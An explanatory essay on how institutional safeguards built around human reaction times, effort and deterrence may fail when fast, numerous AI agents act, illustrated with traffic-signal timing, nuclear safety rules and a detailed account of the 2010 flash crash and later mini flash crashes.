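# Institutions Built for Human Speed and the Arrival of Machine-Speed Agents

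## Why safeguards depend on human speed and scale

A safeguard is a rule, procedure or device that an institution uses to prevent, limit or repair harm. An institution here means a lasting set of rules and roles through which people deal with one another, such as a stock exchange, a court, a bank supervisor or a road authority. Most safeguards took shape when only people acted within institutions. Software now acts there too, often much faster and in far greater numbers than people, and it is unclear how many of the older safeguards still work.

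The yellow traffic light is a small example of a safeguard that depends on human speed. The first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second, gives the formula engineers use to set its length. On level ground the yellow lasts t + 1.47v/(2a) seconds, where t is the driver's reaction time in seconds, v is the approach speed in miles per hour (the 1.47 converts it to feet per second) and a is the braking rate in feet per second squared. Engineers often use one second for t and 10 for a, which gives 3.9 seconds at 40 miles per hour. A one-second reaction time is acceptable only because drivers expect a signal to change; road designers allow longer for surprises.

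Suppose that cars start arriving at 80 miles per hour at a signal timed for 40. The formula now gives a yellow light of 6.9 seconds, but the signal still shows yellow for 3.9, so some drivers can neither stop before the line nor reach it before the light turns red. The safeguard fails because the traffic is faster, even though the lamp works and every driver reacts within one second, as the engineers assumed. An engineer can find and change the assumptions about drivers because the formula has symbols for them, but few rules of a court or a stock exchange come with a formula.

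Machine speed is a pace of action at which no person can notice and respond to single steps as they happen. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out chains of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. It needs no motives of its own. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published an essay arguing that it is a category error to see large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making, and that they have more in common with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. Whether the essay is right matters little for safeguards. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on groups of people and programs, point out that even simple, unintelligent programs can produce outcomes nobody intended once they are numerous and depend on one another.

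### Four assumptions

Many safeguards consist of someone stepping in. For example, a supervisor closes a failing bank, a judge issues an injunction, or an official cancels a mistaken trade. These safeguards depend on the person reacting before the damage becomes permanent.

Safeguards also depend on actions taking people effort, which limits how many they take. An office with three clerks can promise to read every complaint because writing one takes an evening, and few people will spend an evening that way. The office has no rule limiting the number of complaints because it has never needed one.

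Safeguards also depend on differences between actors, which make their errors partly cancel. Suppose 100 traders each misjudge the value of a share by about $10. If their errors are independent, their average judgement is off by only about $1, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the traders all run versions of one program, the average is off by about $7, and it would still be off by about $7 with a million traders. (For n actors with typical error σ and correlation ρ, the typical error of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).)

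People never fully met this condition either. Tsvetkova and colleagues list peer pressure and social influence among the ordinary traits of human actors. In their comparison, machines tend to be faster, more precise and more persistent, but less adaptable and harder to influence. Resistance to influence could reduce herding, in which actors follow others instead of acting on their own information, but it doesn't prevent errors that copies of the same program share from the start.

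Finally, fines, licences, prison terms and reputations all depend on a person whom the authorities can identify and who minds the penalty. On the simplest account, a fine deters an offence when the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. A program does not fear fines, so the threat has to reach whoever built, owns or deployed it. Even then, the threat can change that person's conduct only if they had some control over what the program did.

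These assumptions can fail separately. A very fast program with a known owner leaves a supervisor no time to react, but deterrence may work on the owner as well as before. A thousand slow copies of one model give the supervisor plenty of time, but they all make the same mistake.

### The timing condition

The assumption about reaction can be put exactly. Response time is the time an institution needs to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. Time to harm is the time from the first detectable sign of the problem until nobody can undo the damage. A safeguard that relies on intervention works only if

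detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm.

Engineers of dangerous industrial plants have long worked with this inequality. ManualsLib's *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for industrial control systems, requires the maximum response time of a safety function to be shorter than the "process safety time", which is how long a process can run by itself without becoming dangerous. Engineers following the manual must always assume the maximum. A safety function that responds fast enough on average can still be too slow on a given occasion.

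Nuclear engineers use the condition to divide work between people and machines. A US standard on manual actions at nuclear plants, as summarised by the document catalogue GlobalSpec, sets time requirements for deciding whether an operator may start a safety system or it must start automatically. The standard also covers design changes that make automation unnecessary. When the condition fails, it can therefore be restored either by responding faster or by slowing the harm down.

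The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, added a demand in its 2007 guidance on fires. If a plant wants to rely on operators instead of fire barriers, a crew should show in a timed demonstration that it can finish the job before the fire makes a safe shutdown impossible. The plant then has to allow extra time for anything the demonstration leaves out, such as smoke, faulty instruments, noise, stress, differences between crews and recovery from a first mistake.

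A hypothetical case shows how strict the condition can be. A trading program malfunctions, and the first detectable sign is a loss of $1,000, which then doubles every minute. The firm needs ten minutes to respond: three to notice, five to decide, and two to shut the program down. By then the loss is $1,024,000. Halving the response time to five minutes would cut the loss by a factor of 32, to $32,000. If the firm goes bankrupt at a loss of $100,000, the time to harm is 6.6 minutes.

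| Variation on the invented case | Response time | Time to harm | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 min | 6.6 min | No |
| Shutdown takes no time at all | 8 min | 6.6 min | No |
| Firm can survive a loss of $1 million | 10 min | 9.97 min | No, by two seconds |
| Loss doubles every two minutes | 10 min | 13.3 min | Yes |

A kill switch, which stops one program, one firm's activity or a whole market at once, does not save this firm, because most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Ten times as much capital gives it a little over three more minutes. The firm survives only in the last row, with its original staff, procedures and capital, because the loss grows half as fast.

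A high volume of actions also delays detection. If a reviewer checks one action a minute and an AI agent takes thirty, then after an eight-hour day the agent has taken 14,400 actions and the reviewer has checked 480. Checking the remaining 13,920 would take another 29 working days. A reviewer who goes through the actions in order ends the day looking at what the agent did in its first 16 minutes. The assumptions about effort and reaction therefore fail together, because having too many actions to check means problems are found too late.

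The reviewer could check a random sample. If one action in a hundred is faulty, the reviewer will find the first faulty one after about 100 checks on average, by which time the agent has taken 3,000 actions and made some 30 mistakes. That may be good enough for small, repeated errors. But a single disastrous action has only a one in thirty chance of being checked, and the check may come too late. Alternatively, the institution could put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can override, an automated action. If the reviewer has to approve every step, the agent slows to one action a minute, and whoever deployed it loses most of the speed they wanted from it. The reviewer will then be under pressure to approve each action in two seconds to keep up with the agent.

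### How institutions become competent

Nuclear regulators wrote down the timing conditions their safeguards had to meet. Most other institutions never did, yet many of their safeguards seem to have met such conditions for decades. One explanation is selection, since safeguards that failed to meet them would tend not to last.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how economists can predict the behaviour of firms when nobody running a firm can foresee the results of a decision. Alchian's proposed answer was that firms that make a profit survive, for whatever reason, and firms that make losses disappear. In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, but only one road has gasoline stations. Before long, only the people on that road are still travelling, and an onlooker might call them wise. If the gasoline then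 moves to a different road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again and a new pattern of travel appears, although nobody has changed course.

Real firms also copy one another. Alchian argued that habits such as conventional markups and orthodox accounting ratios, which look like mere custom, are "codified imitations of observed success". A firm can copy a practice without ever learning the reason for it. Copying also appeals to managers because following the usual rule gives them an excuse if things go badly.

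Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, developed a fuller theory from similar ideas. Their basic unit is the routine, an organisation's settled way of doing something. Routines hold a firm's capabilities, largely as tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. This makes routines persistent and hard to copy exactly. When results disappoint, firms search for better routines, and the market selects among those they find.

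A bank might require two signatures on every large transfer to prevent theft. Carrying the paper to a second desk takes an hour, and during that hour somebody usually notices if the amount is wrong, a benefit the bank's founders never planned. If the bank then moves to electronic signatures, which take a second, it still requires two signatures but no longer has that hour to catch errors. Nobody objects to the change because no document ever mentioned the delay.

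Selection can't fully explain why safeguards last. Alchian warned that survival doesn't prove merit, using an example from the mathematician Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is back to even. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, by luck alone. A safeguard that has lasted a century may likewise have lasted because nothing tested it. Alchian's selection also works through profit, and courts and regulators do not go bankrupt. Selection among them has to work through scandals, reforms and the copying of other countries' rules, which is slower and less reliable, so the account fits banks and exchanges better than procedural law.

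### Mismatch

An evolved trait can become harmful when conditions change. Newly hatched sea turtles emerge mostly at night and have to find the water at once. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* explains that they instinctively head for the brighter horizon, which on a natural beach lies over the sea. Lamps along a built-up shore draw them inland, where many die of exhaustion, dehydration or predation.

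*Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) reports how often hatchlings strayed from the path to the sea on one stretch of the Florida coast. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of those nests, or 36%, the tracks of at least five hatchlings strayed, which the researchers attribute mainly to artificial light. Straying was more common on nights with less moonlight, and 39% of the hatchlings that strayed eventually reached the water. The hatchlings were following a rule that served their ancestors well, which is to head toward brightness. They strayed because brightness no longer reliably indicates the direction of the sea on that beach, not because of any defect in the hatchlings.

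Biologists call this mismatch. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as an environmental change that stops a trait from producing the effect natural selection favoured it for, or makes it less effective at doing so. On this definition, mismatch can be harmless or even welcome. Other philosophers, whom Cofnas criticises, count only the harmful cases, and their narrower sense is more useful for safeguards. In institutions, mismatch means that a practice that once worked now fails because the conditions that selected it have changed. The speed of the change matters because adaptation can lag behind it. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) describes an "adaptive lag" in which traits take thousands of generations to adjust, while an environment can change in far fewer.

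The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on Herbert Simon, a theorist of organisations and a pioneer of AI, for the idea that markets, bureaucracies and democracies let people with limited minds manage a complex world. These institutions rely on summaries such as prices, official statistics and opinion polls, which stand in for millions of details that nobody could follow one by one. A summary misleads when it no longer reflects those details. For example, an agency that gauges public concern by counting letters can be misled once a program can write them.

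### The argument and its neighbours

With these pieces in place, the argument that institutions face a mismatch runs as follows.

1. Many safeguards work only while someone can react in time, while effort limits volume, while actors' errors partly cancel, or while the authorities can identify and deter a person.
2. Institutions kept many of these safeguards because they worked among people, for whom the assumptions roughly held, and often nobody recorded the dependence.
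3. Large numbers of AI agents acting at machine speed can make one or more of the assumptions false.
4. Institutions often notice and repair a broken assumption only after it has caused serious harm.

Therefore, some safeguards that have worked well among people will fail among many fast AI agents, even if nobody has weakened the safeguards and no agent malfunctions.

The claim about which safeguards need which assumptions is the least doubtful part of the argument, and for timing, checking it takes little more than arithmetic. Whether AI agents break those assumptions has to be observed in each market and court. The historical claim about selection is hard to prove for any particular rule, because unrecorded reasons leave little trace. Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, which concerns how late institutions notice and repair problems. The conclusion also covers only "some"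 safeguards, and its importance depends heavily on how many.

A plain design error, by contrast, would have caused failure in the original conditions too. The NRC recounts that many nuclear plants relied on a brand of fire barrier, Thermo-Lag, which turned out in the early 1990s not to hold back fire for the required time. The barrier had been inadequate since its installation, and fires had not become any hotter or faster. The test is whether the safeguard would still fail if all the actors were human. The answer is not always clear, because some cases fit both descriptions. A limit set far too loosely may do no harm for thirty years because human traders never come near it, and then fail in the first week of automated trading.

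Mismatch also differs from the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to lag behind technology. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule and courts take years to decide a case, so some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under none. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant applies the idea to AI and recommends soft law, which he considers flawed but better than the alternatives. Soft law consists of standards, guidelines and codes of conduct without direct legal force.

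The pacing problem is that people take time, usually years, to make rules. Mismatch concerns how fast a safeguard operates once it exists, which may be in minutes or seconds. A law that took effect this morning has a mismatch if it gives an official ten minutes to stop something that takes six, while a rule from 1930 may still be sound if the harm it addresses still takes months to build up. Soft law helps with the pacing problem because a committee can rewrite a code faster than a parliament can amend a statute, but it doesn't reduce mismatch if the code still relies on a person to step in. Slow rule-making also leaves a mismatch in place for longer.

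### The case for deliberate design

The main objection to the whole argument is that people can revise an institution's rules, unlike a turtle's instincts. They design safeguards on purpose, monitor them and change them. For example, the Federal Highway Administration's *Yellow Change Intervals*, a fact sheet for local agencies, recommends regularly evaluating and adjusting signal timing. It reports that well-timed yellow lights reduce red-light running by 36 to 50% and crashes by 8 to 14%. Engineers have also reconsidered who is crossing the road. A 100-foot crossing takes 25 seconds at 4 feet per second, the walking speed that the agency's older manual cites from national guidance, but 33 seconds at the 3 feet per second that accessibility guidelines recommend.

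Alchian wrote that purposive behaviour exists, and Nelson and Winter's theory includes deliberate search, so none of them would deny any of this. The dispute is about how much of an institution's competence somebody understands well enough to redesign, and whether the redesign comes before or after serious harm.

The history of nuclear fire safety supports both sides. A fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The NRC investigated, found that the cables ran too close together, and issued detailed rules in 1980, a deliberate repair that took five years. In 2002 an industry representative told the NRC that plants were widely relying on manual actions the agency had never approved, based on their understanding of past practice and existing guidance. Habit had spread even in this closely engineered industry. The NRC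 responded with inspection criteria in 2003 and fuller guidance in 2007.

Delays of that length were tolerable partly because fire stayed the same, so a lesson from 1975 was still valid in 1980. Alchian argued that trial and error loses its value in a changing environment, since nobody can compare the results of different actions under the same conditions. If AI agents grow faster and more numerous every year, the agents that prompted regulators to repair a safeguard may have left the market by the time the repair is finished. This seems to me the strongest argument against relying on revision alone, though its force depends on how quickly agents change in each setting.

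Faster actors can also improve an institution. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite experiments in which trading algorithms made markets more efficient, and evidence that they can cause price spikes and crashes. Their effect depends on how common the algorithms are, how fast they decide and how good their information is. Institutions can automate their safeguards too, as the nuclear standard prescribes when operators are too slow. However, some defenders of slow institutions hold that delay itself protects society.

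Evidence could show which view is better, at least for particular safeguards. If mismatch is the better account, safeguards with good records should start to fail when fast or numerous actors arrive, even though the rules haven't changed and the safeguards had no defect that would have mattered among people. Slowing the actors down or limiting their number should make the safeguards work again. If deliberate design is the better account, institutions should spot the weak assumption in advance or after a minor failure, and each repeated episode should do less damage.

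The most informative comparisons would follow one safeguard across several markets or courts that fast actors entered at different dates. For each market or court, researchers would need to know how quickly the safeguard responds, how quickly harm occurs, and how long it takes to make an effective repair after the first sign of trouble. Single disasters are weaker evidence. The flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within one afternoon, is consistent with either view until someone establishes which safeguards had worked before and why they stopped working. Investigators also study disasters rather than safeguards that handle a million automated actions a day without trouble, so a fair count has to include the uneventful days.

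## What happened in the 2010 flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 lasted about 36 minutes, including the recovery. It began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In a futures contract, two parties agree to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. With the E-mini, no shares change hands. Instead, one party pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the value of the index in cash. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day.

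E-mini contracts trade through an electronic order book, the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, and it stays in the book if nobody will trade at that price yet. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at the best prices in the book. Suppose buyers have placed limit orders for 500 contracts at 1,100 and another 500 at 1,099.75. A market order to sell 700 contracts would fill all the orders at 1,100 and sell the other 200 contracts at 1,099.75, so the price would barely move. If the second group of orders were at 1,050 instead, the same market order would lower the price by more than 4%.

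Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Market makers provide much of it. They buy from people in a hurry to sell, sell to people in a hurry to buy, and earn the small difference between the two prices, while trying never to hold much themselves. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly, often play a similar role. Some market makers in US shares have a formal duty to keep quoting prices, but nobody has that duty in the E-mini.

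The official account is a report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the best-known academic study of the day. It quotes the staff report at length and then tests part of the story on trading records. All times below are New York time.

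### The sell program

Markets were already nervous on 6 May because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it already owned. It was the largest one-day change in any trader's position so far that year. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

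A percentage target like this is itself a safeguard, because a large seller who takes only a small share of the trading should not overwhelm the buyers, and the program slows down automatically when the market is quiet. But it also speeds up when the market is busy. Trading volumes in CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), an account by the company that runs the E-mini market, allow a rough estimate of how much the program sped up.

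| Period (p.m.) | Contracts traded | Average per minute | 9% of that | Time to sell 75,000 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 14,776 | 1,330 | 56 min |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 32,345 | 2,911 | 26 min |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 49,531 | 4,458 | 17 min |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 55,219 | 4,970 | 15 min |

The program's target more than tripled in ten minutes, while the price was falling. Allowing for a one-minute lag, these averages imply that the program sold about 38,000 contracts by 2:45. The regulators' staffs counted about 35,000, so the program seems to have done roughly what its instructions required.

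Some of the extra volume came from the program's own sales. Suppose each contract it sells leads to m trades in all, counting the first sale and every resale until the contract reaches someone who wants to keep it. If everyone else trades B contracts a minute and the program sells s, total volume is B + ms, and the program's target for the next minute is 0.09(B + ms). With B at 14,000, the target settles at about 1,400 contracts a minute if there are no resales (m = 1), 2,300 if m is 5, and 12,600 if m is 10. Once m passes 1/0.09, or about 11, the target grows every minute until the order is complete. Resales alone can therefore make the program sell faster and faster, even though its rule looks cautious. The model leaves out everyone who traded because the price was falling, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the rise in volume on 6 May the program caused.

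The 9% rule used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. That works when most contracts go to people who mean to hold them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes a warning from the regulators' staff report that in volatile times high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

The first buyers of what the program sold included high-frequency traders, other intermediaries, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies and trades like a share. This passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders were selling too, and the E-mini and SPY each fell by about 3%.

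### Fifteen seconds, then a five-second pause

The worst of the fall in the E-mini came just after 2:45. With few buyers left who were willing to hold contracts, the high-frequency traders bought them and quickly resold them to one another, which the regulators' staffs compared to hot potato. According to the staff report, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading made the market look very active by volume, the measure the sell program used.

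By 2:45:28, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts across all prices, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. Trading averaged about 920 contracts a second over those five minutes, so the remaining buy orders equaled little more than one second of trading.

At that moment the exchange's software stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause exists because of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has dropped to a chosen level. In a thin market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If a run of stop orders would take the E-mini price outside a range of six index points, a little over half a percent, the software holds the trades back before they execute. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders execute. The market then reopens, as it does each morning, with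 an auction that matches waiting orders at a single price.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to climb. In an earlier version of their study, dated 2010 and revised in 2014, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reported that the E-mini fell 5.1% over about 13 minutes, then rose 6.4% over the next 23.

CME Group argued that the pause worked very well because it brought buyers back. The company was defending its own market, but Kirilenko and colleagues also presented the pause as a model for fast markets. Large institutions kept selling heavily as the recovery began, so the price didn't recover simply because they had stopped, which makes it more plausible that the pause helped. But bargain hunters might have arrived at 2:45:33 anyway, and a single episode isn't enough to tell.

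Whatever its effect on buyers, the pause met the timing condition because software detected the problem and triggered it before the next trade went through. It lasted five seconds, which was long enough for trading programs to send new orders but gave people very little time to find out what was happening.

### The second collapse

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent. According to the staff report, the highest price paid for a share was $100,000.

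Accenture shares traded at a cent, though no one had judged them to be worth so little. Market makers with a duty to quote prices could meet it with stub quotes, which were offers to buy at a cent or sell at an absurdly high price that they never expected anyone to accept. When the genuine orders were gone, the stub quotes were the best quotes left, and market orders executed against them. At a joint SEC and CFTC meeting later that month, Gregg Berman of the SEC described a share, not named in the minutes, whose buying prices fell almost to zero in five seconds. The price then stayed at the stub-quote level for ten seconds or more. Berman said there were clearly people, "or at least systems", willing to trade the share at a penny.

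Many of the sell orders came from small investors who had left stop-loss orders, which are stop orders used to limit losses. Someone who owns a $40 share might leave an order to sell if the price touches $36. When it does, the order usually becomes a market order. In an ordinary market the share then sells for close to $36, but in an empty order book it can sell for a cent. An investor whose share sold that low would have done better without the order, since most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3:08.

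The New York Stock Exchange had a rule for slowing trade in a share whose price was moving too fast. The rule applied only on that exchange, and software sent the orders on to other exchanges, some of which had far fewer buyers. CME Group uses three cases to place the blame on the stock exchanges. The rule took effect for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and the share reached its low of $39.37 about 83 seconds later. It took effect for Accenture at 2:46:10, and the one-cent trade came 104 seconds after that. But in the third case, 3M reached its low of $67.98 at 2:45:47, nearly five minutes before the New York exchange slowed trading in it, so the rerouting of orders can't explain that fall.

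Afterwards the stock exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Nasdaq announced it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price. Under that rule, the sale of a $50 share for $19 would be cancelled, but a sale at $21 would stand and the seller would lose $29. CME Group cancelled no E-mini trades.

### What the trading records show

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues could check part of this claim because they had the exchange's audit trail, a confidential record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account on each side. The record covers more than 15,000 accounts but doesn't label any of them as, for example, a "market maker", so the researchers sorted them by how they traded.

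The researchers first looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without holding much. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its holdings during the day typically strayed from that final position by no more than 0.5% of volume. About 200 accounts qualified. The 16 that traded most often were classed as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. Traders who built up large positions in one direction became Fundamental Buyers or Fundamental Sellers, and everyone else was a Small Trader or an Opportunistic Trader, a class that includes arbitrageurs. Because the first two classes depended only on behaviour from 3 to 5 May, an account that behaved differently on the 6th kept its label, and the change would show up in the results.

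Neither class was big enough to absorb the sell program. On the four days, the 16 High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. While the price was falling, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, close to the 35,000 that the program sold in the same minutes. Opportunistic Traders took most of the difference. One explanation from economic theory for the regular intermediaries' small holdings is that staying ready to trade costs money, so market makers keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances. A very large order can then find buyers only after the price has dropped far enough to attract them.

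The main test measured how the holdings of each class moved with the price, second by second. The researchers estimated how the amount a class bought or sold in a given second depended on its existing holdings, its trading in the previous second, and the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. They then checked whether this relationship changed while the E-mini was falling. It changed for the Market Makers, but for the High Frequency Traders all but one of the estimated changes were too small to tell apart from chance.

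Failing to find a change is weaker than showing that there was none, and the fall lasted only 808 seconds, which is not much data for detecting a change in two dozen coefficients. The 2014 version also reports a difference between 6 May as a whole and the three earlier days. On the earlier days, the High Frequency Traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick (the smallest possible move) than when it stayed the same. On 6 May the figure was 11. Kirilenko and colleagues attribute the smaller figure to the day's turbulence, since the price was moving many ticks in quick succession and fewer contracts traded at each one.

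Behaviour that had not changed could still do harm. On the three calm days, High Frequency Traders placed 34% of the orders that took contracts from waiting sellers. For the last 100 contracts before the price rose, their share was 58%, and for the first 100 at the new price it fell to 15%. They were very good at buying just before a rise and about equally good at selling just before a fall. Slower traders paid for this, but on a calm day the cost was small and the moves went both ways. Shortly before the pause on 6 May, the same firms rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Sales of that size would have equalled less than 2% of the buy orders in the book at the start of the day, but by 2:45:28 they were almost twice the buy orders it contained.

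The researchers concluded in the 2014 version that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash but had not caused it. They say less about causes in the published study, because holdings and prices affect each other within the same second and their method can't separate the two effects. Their firmest finding is that a crash of this size did not require the fastest traders to behave unusually. A regulator looking for misbehaviour among these 16 accounts would have found much the same trading pattern as the day before.

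### Fragmented markets

Menkveld and Yueshen stress a different weakness in their 2016 paper, subtitled *A cautionary tale about highly fragmented markets* and summarised by Kirilenko and colleagues. The E-mini and SPY follow the same index, so if the E-mini gets cheaper than SPY, an arbitrageur can buy it, sell SPY and pocket the gap. As long as arbitrageurs do this, someone selling E-minis can in effect reach the buyers in both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. The seller would then have reached only the E-mini buyers, and the same order would have pushed the price down much further.

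They also found that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders, which does not fit the common picture of a machine selling contracts at any price. However, a limit order can also execute immediately if its price is low enough.

Their account can be reconciled with the official one, in which arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into shares, if arbitrage worked in the early minutes and broke down near the bottom. CME Group's figures offer some support for this. At the start of the half hour, the E-mini and SPY moved within similar ranges each minute. At the height of the crash, the E-mini's range fell to as little as a fifth of SPY's, which is odd for two products that track the same index. The audit trail isn't enough to settle the question, because it covers only the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange.

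The case for fragmentation as a cause is stronger for the second collapse. In a 2012 study, Madhavan found that the funds that fell to stub-quote prices were ones that traded across many venues. Accenture's fall to a cent after the New York exchange had slowed trading in the stock also supports this explanation.

Which safeguards would help most depends on which account is right. Slowing down large sellers would help if the crash happened because the order was too large for the intermediaries to absorb. If it happened because the link between markets broke, a slower seller might still have been stuck in one market, and pausing all the connected markets together would help more.

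### Thousands of smaller crashes

One afternoon is weak evidence of how high-speed markets generally behave, so in 2013 Johnson and colleagues looked for much smaller and shorter events. They found 18,520 in US share prices. In each, the price moved by at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, over at least ten trades, without reversing. For a $50 share, that is a gain or loss of at least 40 cents. They argued that at such speeds markets enter an "all-machine phase", in which programs react to one another and people are too slow to step in. They also saw a possible connection with financial crises.

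If they are right, the flash crash was only a large and visible example of something that happens constantly. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested the explanation on the S&P 500 shares that traded continuously through 2007 and 2008. They found 5,529 events, slightly more upward than downward, and examined how the best waiting price had moved in each. Programs reacting to one another would send many small orders and move the price in many small steps, whereas one big order, which a person could have sent, would move it in a single jump.

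In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the upward spikes, a single market order moved the price by 0.5% or more. Braun and colleagues conclude that in about 60% of the events most of the move came from one order. That is a little generous, because the average crash in their data was 1.4%, and 0.5% is only about a third of that. Their stricter count is more convincing. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, one order alone moved the price by the full 0.8% needed to qualify as a crash or spike.

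The events were most common where the order book was thin. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 in 2008 and Apple shares had nine. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels, while Apple's was densely filled, so a large order in Goldman made the price jump across the gaps. The number of events rose steeply in September and October 2008, when the financial crisis brought more large orders.

These results undermine the inference that a very fast event was caused by machines reacting to machines, but they don't rule such reactions out. In roughly 40% of the events, no single order accounted for a jump of even 0.5%, and a large order can come from a program as well as a person. The time stamps were also accurate only to the second, so Braun and colleagues spaced the trades within each second evenly and widened the time window from 1.5 seconds to two. They call for a repeat with millisecond data.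 2008 was also an unusual year, and newer rules and programs have spread since.

The two studies do not disagree about the shortage of time. A price that moves by 0.8% in 1.5 seconds has moved before anyone can react, whether a fund manager or a large number of programs caused it. Prices also do not always recover. In Braun and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but in about 30% the price had recovered less than a fifth of the move many trades later.

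### Which safeguards ran out of time

On 6 May, events moved too fast for any safeguard that relied on someone seeing a share collapse and deciding what to do. When buying prices vanish in five seconds, an exchange official can't find out why and order a halt, and an investor can't withdraw a stop-loss order. People couldn't have responded in the last 15 seconds before the pause in E-mini trading either.

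The mutual fund company had longer to react. In the thirteen and a half minutes between the start of its program and the bottom of the market, volume more than tripled and the price dropped by 5%, so a trader who was watching closely had time to notice and intervene. The program lacked a price limit, which would have worked at any speed.

The circuit breakers for the whole stock market did not trigger because the fall was too small. These rules stop all trading after a set drop in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. The smallest drop that counted was 10%, and the Dow fell by about 1,010 points, or 9%. A faster circuit breaker with the same threshold would not have triggered either. The rules depended only on the index, so the share price of Accenture, which was not one of the 30 companies, could fall to a cent without triggering them.

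The New York exchange's brake on single shares failed because the exchanges were not coordinated. It acted within seconds or minutes, and well before the worst trade in Accenture, but it did not bind the other exchanges.

Stub quotes and stop-loss orders are harder to classify. The rule was badly designed from the start in letting a market maker meet its duty to quote by bidding one cent, but this did little damage while people handled the orders. A broker on the telephone would hardly have sold a client's Accenture shares for a cent without asking first. Nobody had written this safeguard down, and the software that replaced the broker lacked it. This is close to the mismatch described in the previous section, although the loss of a human check caused it as much as speed did.

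The cancellation of trades, by contrast, succeeded partly because settlement was slow. Buyers and sellers did not exchange money and shares at the moment of a trade, and many of the trades were still unsettled on 10 May, four days after the crash. The exchanges therefore had hours to decide whether to cancel trades that had taken milliseconds. In terms of the timing condition, slow settlement lengthened the time to harm, but only for trades beyond the 60% line. Sales at half price were within that line and stood.

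Finding out what had happened took far longer than the crash. The regulators' staffs published the *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* twelve days after the crash. They noted that trading ran in microseconds, while data collection was neither standardised nor fully automated. The final report is dated 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. An advisory committee made recommendations in February 2011, and exchanges went on to adopt new trading halts for single shares. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market on the day of the crash.

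## How trading halts work and how they have performed

US stock exchanges adopted their first market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%. These circuit breakers were meant to give traders time to check the news, raise money and decide whether shares had become cheap.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by just under 10%, the smallest drop that could halt trading. A 10% fall would not have stopped trading anyway, because the crash came after 2:30 p.m., when only a fall of at least 20% triggered a halt. The 10% halt lasted at least half an hour, and a halt that long made little sense shortly before the 4 p.m. close.

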